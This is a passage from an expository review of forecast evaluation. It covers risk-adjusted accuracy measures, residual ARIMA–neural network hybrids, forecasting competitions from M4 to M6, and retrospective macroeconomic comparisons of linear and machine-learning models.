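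Goulet Coulombe uses measures from finance to describe how reliable a gain is. The "return" in each quarter, $r_t$, is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss. The table applies the measures to Model B from the four-quarter example, with Model A as the benchmark and absolute error as the loss. The returns are 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and −2.0.

| Measure | Definition | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Mean of $r_t$ | 0.15 |
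| Sharpe ratio | Average return divided by the standard deviation of returns | 0.10 |
| Sortino ratio | Average return divided by the root mean square of returns, with gains set to zero | 0.15 |
| Omega ratio | Sum of gains divided by sum of losses | 1.30 |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in the cumulative return from an earlier peak | 2.00 |

Model B is better on average, but it loses more than 75% of its accumulated gain in the slump. If returns are uncorrelated over time, multiplying the Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt P$ gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic, apart from a small difference in the variance calculation. The Sortino ratio penalises only the quarters when the model did worse than the benchmark.

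Risk-adjusted measures such as the Sortino ratio can distinguish between models with similar average gains. In forecasts of US unemployment four quarters ahead from 2007 to 2019, a random forest lowered the mean squared error by 20% relative to an autoregression, and a neural network lowered it by 18%. The random forest's Sortino ratio was 4.8, and the neural network's was 0.5. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, neural networks had a larger average gain than the survey of professional forecasters but a lower Sortino ratio, 1.09 against 1.80.

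Goulet Coulombe also introduces an "Edge Ratio", which compares a model each quarter with the best of the others. It divides the total margin of the model's wins by the total margin of its losses, then multiplies by the number of competitors so that a model with no special advantage scores about 1. For GDP one quarter ahead, an autoregression with added factors scored 0.85 and the professional forecasters 0.08. The factor model did poorly most of the time but occasionally predicted something the other models missed. That could make it useful in a combination, although the ratio is calculated in hindsight and a forecaster would not know in advance when to use the model.

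Risk-adjusted measures can't capture risk unless the sample includes bad quarters. Over the first three quarters of the example, Model B never does worse than Model A, so its losses are zero and its Sortino ratio is infinite. A very high ratio in a real study may depend on only a few losing quarters. Goulet Coulombe calls the post-pandemic ratios, which cover only 13 to 17 quarters, suggestive.

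## Experiments with two-stage hybrid models

A residual hybrid adds a machine-learning correction to an econometric forecast. Its standard form comes from Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, who treated a series as the sum of a linear part $L_t$ and a nonlinear part $N_t$:

$$y_t=L_t+N_t$$

The forecaster first fits an ARIMA model, an autoregression that can also use past errors and can work with changes in the series instead of its level. Subtracting its fitted values $\hat L_t$ from the data gives the residuals $e_t=y_t-\hat L_t$. The forecaster then trains a neural network $f$ to predict each residual from the previous $q$ residuals, and adds its prediction to the linear forecast:

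$$\hat y_t=\hat L_t+\hat e_t,\qquad \hat e_t=f(e_{t-1},\dots,e_{t-q})$$

If the ARIMA model predicts growth of 2% and the network predicts that this will be 0.3 percentage points too low, the hybrid predicts 2.3%. Zhang found that this correction clearly improved ARIMA forecasts of three much-studied series: sunspot numbers, Canadian lynx catches and the pound–dollar exchange rate.

### What the method assumes

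The network can help only if the residuals contain a pattern it can learn. The residuals of a well-fitted linear model are uncorrelated over time, but they can still be predictable. Suppose the residual averages +0.5 after a large residual of either sign and −0.5 after a small one. The effects of positive and negative residuals cancel in the correlation, so a network can learn this pattern but an autoregression can't.

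Two-stage hybrids also assume that the series is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear part. If a nonlinear effect raises sales by 10%, it adds 10 to a linear forecast of 100 and 20 to one of 200, but a network that receives only past residuals has no direct information about the level of the forecast. Taking logarithms of the series first solves this problem, because it turns the product into a sum.

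Even a real pattern may not be enough. The hybrid's error is $e-\hat e$, so the correction changes the mean squared error by

$$\mathrm E[\hat e^2]-2\,\mathrm E[e\hat e]$$

It therefore helps only if

$$k=\frac{\mathrm E[e\hat e]}{\mathrm E[\hat e^2]}>\frac12$$

where $k$ is the slope from a regression of the actual residuals on the predicted ones. Suppose that the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the corrections a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two have a correlation of 0.3, the correction lowers the mean squared error by 5%. If the correlation is 0.2, the network has still found something real, but its corrections are too large and the mean squared error rises by 5%. If the correlation is zero, it rises by 25%. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (2025) gives the same warning about its own hybrid, which can do worse than the linear model if the residuals are pure noise.

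### An early test on nine monthly series

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, tested the method on nine monthly US series. Five were Census Bureau retail trade series with 120 months of data each, and four were Federal Reserve production series with 384 to 660 months. They used a plain autoregression as the linear model and forecast one month ahead. They reserved the last 12 months of each series for testing and the 12 months before that for validation.

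The experiments used 256 network designs, with different numbers of lagged inputs and hidden units, for both the networks and the hybrids. Each design was trained from 30 random starts. The table shows the RMSE in the test months. The figures for the network and the hybrid are averages over the 30 starts of the best design.

| Series | Autoregression | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 551.84 | 628.70 | 726.56 |
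| Hardware stores | 25.75 | 35.70 | 25.39 |
| Clothing stores | 350.49 | 372.50 | 381.76 |
| Furniture stores | 179.65 | 173.10 | 173.03 |
| Bookstores | 111.17 | 91.51 | 99.33 |
| Durable goods | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.71 |
| Fuels | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| Consumer goods | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Total production | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.83 |

The hybrid beat the autoregression on six of the nine series, but by less than 3% on four of them. On retail sales, its RMSE was 32% higher than the autoregression's. Across all nine series, its RMSE was on average 2.5% higher.

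Taskaya-Temizel and Casey write that a single model beat the hybrid on five of the nine series, but their tables show this for only four: retail sales, clothing, bookstores and consumer goods. The fifth may be furniture, where the network and the hybrid were practically tied.

On retail sales, correcting the forecasts with the network's predictions of the residuals raised the mean squared error by 73%, so making no correction would have been better. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey concluded that these residuals were largely random and that the network had nothing useful to learn from them. Corrections unrelated to the residuals would raise the error that much if their standard deviation were about 86% of the residuals' standard deviation.

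The network also had only about 56 training examples, because 24 months were set aside and others were lost to differencing and lags. The selected design used 28 lagged residuals and two hidden units, so it had about 60 weights, and a network with more weights than examples can fit noise almost perfectly.

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also suggest that the autoregression had failed to remove long cycles from retail sales, since the best design used such long lags. This is compatible with the noise explanation, because the training residuals covered about 84 months, or three separate stretches of 28, which is too few to learn a long cycle reliably.

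### Choosing the design on the test months

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey calculated each network design's RMSE in the test months and appear to have selected the design with the lowest average RMSE in those months. They mention using the validation months for model selection only when they discuss the autoregressions.

This kind of leakage favours the networks and the hybrids, and its effect can be large. For networks used alone on retail sales, the average RMSE over all 256 designs was 1,447, compared with 629 for the selected design. Several of the hybrid's improvements over the autoregression are small enough that the selection could easily explain them. The hybrid's failure on retail sales is more convincing, because even the best of 256 designs, chosen with hindsight, was much worse than the autoregression.

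Also selecting the best random start makes the networks look even better. Averaged over the 30 starts, the networks beat the autoregression on two of the nine series. With the best start for each series, they beat it on eight, but no forecaster could have known in advance which start would be best.

A hybrid can also look good because its linear benchmark is poor. Zhang and Qi had earlier studied the same nine series, and their hybrid beat their ARIMA model on all of them. On total production, the hybrid reduced the RMSE from 8.94 to 0.85. But Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's autoregression, which had 15 lags and no network, also had an RMSE of 0.85. In *Are ARIMA neural network hybrids better than single models?*, Taşkaya Temizel and Ahmad (2005) found that a plain autoregression also worked better than the more complex ARIMA model as the linear part of a hybrid for economic and financial series.

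### Regressions inside a tree

The model-averaging regression tree reverses the order of the two stages. Lehrer and Xie proposed the method in 2018, and in *The Bigger Picture* (2022) they used it to forecast film revenue, which may depend on different things for different kinds of film. A regression tree first sorts the films into groups. Within each group, the method then fits several linear regressions with different predictors and uses a weighted average of their forecasts in place of the group's average revenue.

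Suppose the tree puts a new film in a group with average revenue of $40 million. One regression uses the film's budget and predicts $50 million, while another uses social media activity and predicts $60 million. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the forecast is $53 million. Unlike a group average, the regressions can predict values outside the range of past outcomes. But each regression is estimated from only one group's data, so a tree with many splits may leave too few observations to estimate it well.

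Liu and Xie (2019) compared nine methods on film-industry and social media data, including a hybrid of model averaging and machine learning. The machine-learning methods handled short-run noise better, while the econometric methods handled the long-run trend better. The hybrid tended to predict best once Liu and Xie accounted for differences within the sample.

The results for economic and financial series are mixed. Xie and colleagues also used hybrids to forecast the VIX, the US volatility index, and euro-area consumer prices. Ng's account of a 2020 talk by Xie and Yu reports that the model-averaging tree was more accurate than either econometric or machine-learning models on euro-area inflation, but less accurate than econometric models on the VIX. Xie and Yu attributed the VIX result to the series being strongly linear. If the same line fits every group the tree creates, splitting the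 data only makes the line harder to estimate.

### Recent tests against both components

A much larger test than the 2005 one also produced unfavourable results for the residual hybrid. Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, forecast the volatility of three US stock funds and two individual shares, using hourly data from January 2020 to January 2023. Their target was the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared hourly returns. They had about 4,600 observations per asset and used the last 40% for testing, which gave more than 1,800 forecasts for each.

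The econometric model was a version of the heterogeneous autoregression (HAR), a standard volatility model. It regressed the target on its latest value and its averages over the last three and six observations. The machine-learning model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it. The hybrid applied an LSTM to the HAR model's residuals.

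| Model | Mean squared error, average of five assets |
|---|---|
| HAR | 0.3049 |
| LSTM | 0.2649 |
| HAR with LSTM on the residuals | 0.3594 |

The hybrid's mean squared error was 18% higher than the HAR model's and 36% higher than the LSTM's. It was less accurate than both on all five assets, and every difference was significant in Diebold–Mariano tests. Lian and colleagues chose among nine network designs by their errors in the test period. This helped both the LSTM and the hybrid, so it may have exaggerated the LSTM's lead over the HAR model, but it can't explain why the hybrid was less accurate than the HAR model. The HAR model was a modest benchmark, with a mean squared error about 7% below that of a no-change forecast.

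Lian and colleagues point out that a good linear model can remove much of the predictable variation along with the rest, leaving residuals that are smaller but no easier to forecast. The HAR model's residuals looked ideal for a second stage by the usual checks because, in the test period, they had about 74% less variance than the target and almost no correlation from one hour to the next.

Noise does not fully explain this case, however. The HAR model's errors had a correlation of −0.37 with the errors six observations earlier, probably partly because a large return enters the six-hour sum and drops out six observations later. If that correlation were stable, a linear correction based on the error six observations earlier would have lowered the mean squared error by about 14%, to roughly 0.26, which is about as accurate as the LSTM. The residuals therefore seem to have contained a useful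 pattern that the network did not capture, even though the selected designs all came from a range with lookbacks of five to 20 observations.

One possible cause is that Lian and colleagues trained the network on residuals from the data used to fit the HAR model, but gave it out-of-sample forecast errors in the test period. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of this difference.

Results were less negative in Goulet Coulombe's 2020 comparison of US GDP forecasts, where the residual hybrid beat the autoregression but not the random forest. *Hybrid SARIMA LSTM Model for Local Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a hybrid of a seasonal ARIMA model and an LSTM accumulated errors more slowly than either model alone, helped by a factor that stopped errors in the corrections from building up. But temperature has a regular yearly cycle, and the LSTM alone was unsuitable for long forecasts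 without new observations, so we can infer little from this result about predicting GDP one quarter ahead.

Giving the network more than the residuals may work better. *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (2025) supplies it with past exchange rates, macroeconomic variables and the residuals of an ARFIMA model, a relative of ARIMA in which the effects of shocks fade slowly. The paper also tests the network with residuals from three other models instead, and with no residuals at all. The last test is particularly useful because the network and its other inputs stay the same. The paper concludes that the hybrid's accuracy depends on both the network and the ARFIMA residuals.

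*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) cites a study of US macroeconomic data from FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD, which found that the most accurate forecasts came from fitting a Bayesian vector autoregression and then forecasting its residuals with a pretrained time-series model. A vector autoregression predicts several series from the past values of all of them, and the Bayesian version keeps its many coefficients from fitting noise. A pretrained model suits the second stage because it can forecast the residuals without estimating dozens of weights from a short sample.

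### Hybrids that do not answer the question

Some studies use "hybrid" for a combination of two machine-learning models. *Forecasting Central Bank Policy Rates Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sodnomdavaa, Badrakh and colleagues, 2026) reports its lowest RMSE for forecasts of Mongolia's central bank rate, 0.145, from a combination of XGBoost and gradient boosting. XGBoost, itself a form of gradient boosting, had an RMSE of 0.157 alone, and a linear regression had one of 0.263. The combination was more accurate than either of its components, but neither was an econometric model, so the result isn't evidence about combining machine-learning and econometric forecasts.

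The ranking is also based on very little data, a test period of 24 months covering 2023 and 2024. The combination had an MAE of only 0.033 but an RMSE of 0.145, so a single month must account for at least 79% of its total squared error.

Other studies combine a machine-learning model with an econometric one but emphasise how the hybrid compares with only one of the two. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine learning models better volatility forecasting?*, fed volatility estimates from GARCH models into an LSTM neural network. GARCH models predict the variance of returns from recent squared returns and past variance. The hybrid's error was 5.70% for one-day forecasts of a Bitcoin volatility index, compared with over 10% for every GARCH model.

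That is a large gain, but the index comes from option prices, while a GARCH model estimates the volatility of returns. The LSTM could learn the usual gap between the two, so some of the gain may come from training on the index. To show that the GARCH estimates contributed, the comparison would need to include an LSTM trained only on past values of the index.

### When a residual hybrid should help

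A residual hybrid is most likely to be more accurate than its parts when the linear model handles something the machine-learning model does badly, such as a trend, and leaves a stable nonlinear pattern in the residuals with enough data to learn it. Quarterly macroeconomic series often have a trend, but they seldom have enough observations for the second stage. The volatility experiment suggests that even thousands of observations are not enough if the second stage is poorly matched to the pattern in the residuals.

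Forecasters can limit the damage by shrinking the correction. They can estimate the slope $k$ on validation data and add $k\hat e$ instead of $\hat e$, which brings the hybrid back to the linear model when the network detects no pattern in the residuals. *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) makes a linear correction by default, using a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and refines it with a neural network only under certain conditions. Forecasters can also train the network on past forecast errors instead of fitted residuals, so that it learns from the kind of error it will have to predict. Training both parts together, as the winner of the M4 forecasting competition did, avoids fixing the linear part in advance.

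To show that the hybrid itself adds accuracy, a study should compare it with a well-specified linear model and with the same machine-learning model trained directly on the original series. The machine-learning model should have the same outside information and the same number of designs to choose from in both the hybrid and the direct version, and the designs should be chosen before the test period. A linear correction of the residuals is also a useful benchmark because it shows whether the gain requires a nonlinear model.

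The comparison should also include an equal-weight pool of the two components, which needs no second stage. A mean forecast is never worse than its average member, which puts an upper limit on the pool's error in these experiments. For Lian and colleagues' five assets, the pool's mean squared error could not have exceeded 0.285, compared with the hybrid's 0.359. On Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's retail series, a pool of the autoregression and a network would have had an average RMSE of at most 590 over the 30 starts, compared with the hybrid's 727.

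## Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers choose the data and hold back the outcomes, and anyone can enter, whereas the researchers in the previous section chose their own data, models and test periods. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since 1982. After M4 in 2018, Makridakis concluded that single methods were of limited value and that hybrids and combinations were the way forward, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. Two years later, machine-learning models took all the top places in M5.

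### What a competition controls and what it leaves out

Entrants cannot choose a model by its test errors when the outcomes are hidden. In the M5 Accuracy competition, each of the 5,507 teams could submit many sets of forecasts but had to pick one for the final ranking without knowing its score. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that 415 teams beat the best benchmark with the set they picked, and that 672 would have done so if every team had picked its best set.

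Information about the hidden values can still leak, however. The M4 series came from different periods, so the published history of one series could cover the same dates as the hidden future of another. In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel and colleagues (2020) forecast daily series partly by looking for other series that had moved in the same way. Most of their improvement over a no-change forecast came from this method, and they attributed part of that improvement to leakage.

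Competitions also leave out much of what an economic forecaster does. M4 had a macroeconomic category, but entrants received only columns of numbers with a broad label such as "finance" or "macro". Without names or dates, they could not match a series with interest rates or survey data. M4 therefore tested how well methods extrapolate a series from its own past, not how well a random forest with hundreds of predictors forecasts GDP. *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (Brundage, 2019) also notes differences between the competition and the problems practitioners face.

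### How M4 scored the forecasts

M4 had 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly, in different units. An average RMSE over all of them would mostly reflect the series with the largest numbers, so the organisers used two scaled measures of absolute error. For forecasts of the next $h$ periods, they are

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}\qquad\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE of the forecasts}}{\text{MAE of a seasonal no-change forecast on the training data}}$$

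The sMAPE is a percentage error that divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome. The final score, the overall weighted average (OWA), compares both measures with those of Naïve2, a no-change forecast with a seasonal adjustment:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naïve2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naïve2}}}\right)$$

A method whose sMAPE is 12% lower than Naïve2's and whose MASE is 8% lower has an OWA of 0.90. Both measures use absolute errors, so they tend to reward forecasts of the median rather than the mean.

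The main benchmark, Comb, was the simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts: one with no trend, one with a linear trend and one with a trend that flattens out. To do well, an entry therefore had to beat a combination of standard methods.

### What M4 found

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, with an sMAPE almost 10% lower than that of the Comb benchmark. The runner-up was a weighted combination of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method.

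None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve2 (an OWA below 1).

Much simpler pools came close to the top of the M4 rankings. Wang and colleagues note that the median of four simple statistical models came sixth overall and that an equal-weight pool came third on the yearly series. Most of M4's evidence for combining is therefore about pools of statistical methods, and its evidence for combining statistical and machine-learning methods comes mainly from the top two entries.

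### The winning hybrid

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the winning entry. For a series with one seasonal pattern, exponential smoothing updates a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$:

$$l_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}\qquad\qquad s_{t+K}=\beta\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t$$

where $K$ is the number of periods in a year for quarterly or monthly data. The method divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes the results $x_t$ to a network of LSTMs. The network predicts how far the series will move from its current level, and the method then reverses the scaling:

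$$\hat y_{t+j}=l_t\times s_{t+j}\times \exp\big(\text{NN}_j(x_t)\big)$$

If the level is 200, the seasonal factor is 1.1 and the network's output is 0.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.1 × 1.051, or about 231.

Each series has its own smoothing coefficients and starting seasonal factors, while many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all of these together to reduce the forecast error. In a two-stage residual hybrid, by contrast, the linear model is fixed before the network is trained. Smyl had earlier tried networks on data from the third competition, M3, after removing the seasonal pattern in a separate step. The networks were more accurate than classical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones, where the seasonal adjustment mattered.

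Joint training was only one reason for the win. Smyl thinks the entry might have lost without a penalty that kept the level smooth and so stopped the network from fitting false seasonal patterns. The entry also averaged many forecasts. For each yearly series, Smyl averaged between 96 and 180 forecasts, taken from the best four of five networks, the last four or five rounds of training, and six to nine separate runs. Smyl gives no M4 score for the hybrid without this averaging, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from joining the two kinds of model.

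The hybrid did less well on daily and weekly series, which were a small part of the data. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95%. After the competition, Smyl let the smoothing coefficients adjust faster, which brought the daily and weekly results up to the level of the best benchmarks.

### Weights learned from the features of a series

The runner-up, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, kept the standard methods separate and used machine learning only to set their weights. They held back the end of each series, forecast it with every method and recorded the errors. They also described each series by features such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. Boosted trees then learned which methods to favour for which features. For a series with features $x$, the trees give each method $m$ a score $g_m(x)$, and the weights are

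$$w_m(x)=\frac{\exp(g_m(x))}{\sum_k\exp(g_k(x))}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Most of the weight might go to a seasonal method when a series is strongly seasonal, while the weight for an erratic series might be spread more evenly across the methods.

Montero-Manso and colleagues got around the forecast combination puzzle by estimating one weighting rule from up to 100,000 series, which greatly reduces the sampling error in the weights. A forecaster interested only in US GDP could use a rule estimated from other series, but it would help only if GDP behaved like those series.

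### M5 and the success of boosted trees

Entrants in M5 had to forecast Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, or 30,490 product-store series. Totals by product, department, store, state and other groupings brought the number of series to 42,840. Entrants also received data on prices, holidays and the days when shoppers could use food assistance benefits.

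Many products sell nothing on most days. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days and five units on the others, its median is zero, but a shop that orders nothing will run out. The organisers therefore switched to squared errors, which are smallest on average when the forecast is the mean, which is two units in this example. They divided each series' RMSE by the root mean square of its day-to-day changes in the training data, then averaged the results with weights based on the value of sales. This score is called the WRMSSE.

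The best benchmark used exponential smoothing to forecast sales of each product in each store, then added up the forecasts to get the totals. Its WRMSSE was 0.671. YeonJun Im won with 0.520, which is 22.4% lower. The top 50 teams all beat the benchmark by at least 14%.

Im used LightGBM, a fast implementation of boosted trees. Im trained one model for each store, one for each product category within a store, and one for each department within a store. Each had two versions, one of which used its own earlier forecasts as inputs. This made 220 models in total, and the forecast for each product in each store was the equal-weight average of six of them. In validation, the versions that used their own forecasts were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both.

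The second-place entry averaged five sets of LightGBM forecasts, after scaling them to match a neural network's forecasts of the larger totals. The third averaged the forecasts of 43 neural networks. These results support averaging machine-learning models with one another, but they provide little evidence about whether adding an econometric model helps.

The entry closest to a combination of machine-learning and econometric forecasts came 17th. It was an equal-weight average of LightGBM and a linear regression fitted to all the series together, and its score was 17.7% below the benchmark's. Makridakis and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two models, so it is unclear whether the regression helped.

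### Why machine learning lost M4 and won M5

Makridakis and colleagues explain this mainly by cross-learning, the training of one model on many series. Smyl considers cross-learning a requirement for using machine learning successfully. The M4 series were mostly unrelated and covered different dates, and many were short. The M5 series came from one company, covered the same days and responded to the same holidays. A single M5 model could learn from up to 58 million daily observations of products in stores, while a model of US GDP has about 300 quarterly observations.

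Cross-learning cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not consistently improve accuracy in the organisers' benchmarks. Training a neural network across series instead of on one series at a time lowered the WRMSSE from 0.977 to 0.961, but for random forests the same change raised it from 1.010 to 1.065. These benchmarks were crude, using only three short samples from each series and no prices or holidays, so they mainly show that having many series is not enough.

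Adding holidays and benefit days to an exponential smoothing model of total sales lowered its overall WRMSSE by 6%, and adding them to an ARIMA model lowered it by 13%. The winning entries used these variables and prices, while the best benchmark used none of them. The 22.4% gap therefore reflects better data as well as better models.

Macroeconomic forecasters can get related series by using data from many countries or regions, but even Fen and Undavia's pooled country data had only 2,581 observations. The M5 result is therefore weak evidence about GDP forecasts.

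### What M6 adds

M6 tested forecasts live, whereas M4 and M5 each used one period that had already ended. In each of 12 rounds from March 2022, entrants forecast how 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return over the next four weeks. They gave the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the ranking.

The competition scored forecasts by the ranked probability score, which averages the squared gaps between the forecast and actual cumulative probabilities and so penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives each quintile a probability of 20% scores 0.16.

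Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report in *The M6 forecasting competition* that only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat this simple forecast over the year, and only three beat it in every round. Eleven teams beat the benchmarks for both forecasting and investment, but none of them improved on the simple forecast's score of 0.16 by more than 2.2%. Most entrants also lost interest in updating their forecasts, and only 26 teams submitted new ones every round, including all five winners of the forecasting prize.

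Makridakis and colleagues conclude that averaging the teams' forecasts added value. Some of that gain is guaranteed, because the mean of the teams' probability forecasts cannot score worse than the average team. The average team scored 0.179, much worse than the simple forecast, so beating it is a small achievement. Makridakis and colleagues also tested averages of only the best teams, but they chose those teams by their final scores, which nobody knew in advance.

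### Do the competitions show that combining works?

Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in the M4 competition were combinations, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all entries were combinations. If 70% were, we would expect about 12 of the top 17 to be combinations even if combining had no effect on accuracy. The 12 were also not independent, because statistical pools tend to use the same few methods.

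There are clear signs that some M5 entries were similar. Entrants shared about 650 scripts on Kaggle, the website that hosted the competition, and the teams in 22nd and 23rd place had identical scores at all 12 levels of aggregation. Makridakis and colleagues write that the top 50 methods were all machine-learning methods, but they obtained descriptions of only 17.

The gaps between the leading teams are also too small to show that averaging decided their ranking. In M5, the teams in third, fourth and fifth place all had a WRMSSE of 0.536. The third-placed team averaged 43 networks, while the descriptions of the other two mention no averaging.

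The number of series makes such rankings look more certain than they are. Each of the 12 levels had equal weight in the WRMSSE, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The top nine levels had three quarters of the weight but contained only 154 series. Every score came from the same 28 days. When the organisers ranked the methods on each series and counted all series equally, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th.

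The organisers' own combinations show how much the apparent benefit of combining can depend on the accuracy measure. The organisers averaged the forecasts from four pairs of benchmarks, some of them "bottom-up" (forecasting each product in each store and adding up the results) and some "top-down" (forecasting total sales and dividing the total among products and stores).

| Pair | WRMSSE of the first | WRMSSE of the second | WRMSSE of the average forecast |
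|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.908 | 0.723 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, top-down | 0.720 | 0.796 | 0.745 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down and bottom-up | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Neural networks, separate and cross-learning | 0.977 | 0.961 | 0.953 |

Makridakis and colleagues cite the first and third pairs as evidence for combining and write that the averages outperformed their components. On the official score, only the fourth average outperformed its components. But all four ranked better on average than both of their components when every series counted equally.

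The condition for equal weights explains the difference. For individual products in individual stores, the two bottom-up methods in the first row were almost equally accurate, at 0.915 and 0.917, and their average was more accurate than either, at 0.907. For total sales, the ARIMA model's error was 1.95 times that of exponential smoothing, which is above the limit of 1.73 for uncorrelated errors. The average was much worse than exponential smoothing alone, at 0.522 against 0.426.

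The organisers have several answers to the criticism that they read too much into the winners. Combining did well in all five of the first M competitions, under different rules and on different data. They also wrote down ten predictions five days before M5 began, and they report that most of those about point-forecast accuracy came true. In M4, the five most accurate methods were also the top five by average rank. These are good reasons to believe that a combination is usually a safe choice, but they do not show that it will be more accurate than its best member, or that it gains from including both machine-learning and econometric models.

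### Later analyses

After M5, Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the five entries that had done best at one or more levels. The average had a WRMSSE of 0.510, 2% lower than the winner's. It was more accurate than any of the five entries, whose scores ranged from 0.520 to 0.561, but the organisers had chosen those entries after seeing the results.

Another M5 entry blended boosted trees with neural networks, which are both machine-learning models rather than econometric ones. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) attributes the entry's success largely to the variety of its models and to careful validation, though this is the entrants' own explanation.

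The evidence from M4 data is more relevant to combining machine-learning and econometric forecasts. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reproduced important M4 results and added models that learn from one series at a time. Simple hybrids improved on some statistical models. Pure machine-learning models beat the statistical ones on hourly series and came close to Smyl's winning entry. Hourly series are long, so this result fits the view that machine learning did badly in M4 partly because it had too little data.

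*Benchmark Results*, from the small software project temporalcv, reran single models on 4,773 M4 series in December 2025 and found that the best model depended on the frequency of the data. It did not test combinations.

None of these later tests had hidden outcomes, because the organisers published the M4 and M5 test data after each competition. Anyone can now tune a model on that data, and a pretrained model may have been trained on it.

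## Retrospective comparisons on macroeconomic data

M4 entrants had to forecast series without names or dates. Economists who test models on past macroeconomic data know that a series is, say, US unemployment, and they can use hundreds of related series to predict it. They also already know the values being forecast, which makes it easy to choose models that happen to suit the test period.

### Linear models, neural networks and pools on 215 series

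Stock and Watson ran the first large test in the late 1990s. In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, they used data from 1959 to 1996 to forecast 215 monthly US series at three horizons. They compared 49 methods and several ways of pooling the forecasts. The methods were autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth transition autoregressions, whose coefficients move gradually between two sets of values. Each forecast used only earlier data from the same series.

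The best single method overall was an autoregression with a unit-root pretest, which checks whether a series tends to return to a stable path after a shock. If the series doesn't, the autoregression predicts changes instead of levels. Pooled forecasts from this and the other methods were more accurate than forecasts from this method alone.

"Best overall" means best across all 215 series, and another method may have been better for any one of them. The result also doesn't show by itself that the neural networks contributed, because a pool of autoregressions and exponential smoothing can also beat both of its members, as it did on Bates and Granger's airline data. Measuring the networks' contribution would require comparing pools with and without them. Linear models had also done well in an earlier test on nine macroeconomic variables by Swanson and White (1995), where linear vector autoregressions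 that adapted to new data often outperformed a range of univariate models.

Combining weak forecasts can still produce a good one. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts from individual predictors, up to 73 per country, for 1959 to 1999. The individual forecasts were on average less accurate than an autoregression, and a predictor that worked in one country or period often failed in another. The combinations nevertheless often beat the autoregression.

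The formula for the RMSE of the mean of equally accurate forecasts shows how the mean can be more accurate than an autoregression even when each forecast is less accurate. Suppose that 30 unbiased forecasts each have an RMSE 10% above the autoregression's. The mean forecast's RMSE is 7% below the autoregression's if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, but almost 5% above it if the correlation is 0.9.

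### Changing one feature of a model at a time

When a random forest beats an autoregression, the reason could be its nonlinearity, its larger set of predictors or the way the researcher tuned it. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, separated these effects. They forecast five monthly US variables at five horizons over almost 40 years, starting from two standard models, an autoregression and an autoregression with added factors. They then changed four features:

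- **Nonlinearity.** They replaced the linear equation with a random forest or with kernel ridge regression, which fits a penalised regression to nonlinear transformations of the predictors.
- **Regularisation.** They replaced the factors with penalties on the coefficients. Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients towards zero, the lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, and the elastic net mixes the two.
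- **Tuning.** They varied the method for choosing settings such as the number of lags.
- **Loss.** They replaced squared error in the fitting with the loss used in support vector regression, which ignores small errors.

To put all the variables on one scale, they converted the squared error in each month to

$$R^2_t=1-\frac{e_t^2}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

and compared models that differed in only one feature, for the same variable, horizon and month. If the variance is 4 and a linear model misses by 2 points, its $R^2_t$ is 0. A nonlinear model that misses by 1 point has an $R^2_t$ of 0.75. The average of such differences is the effect of nonlinearity.

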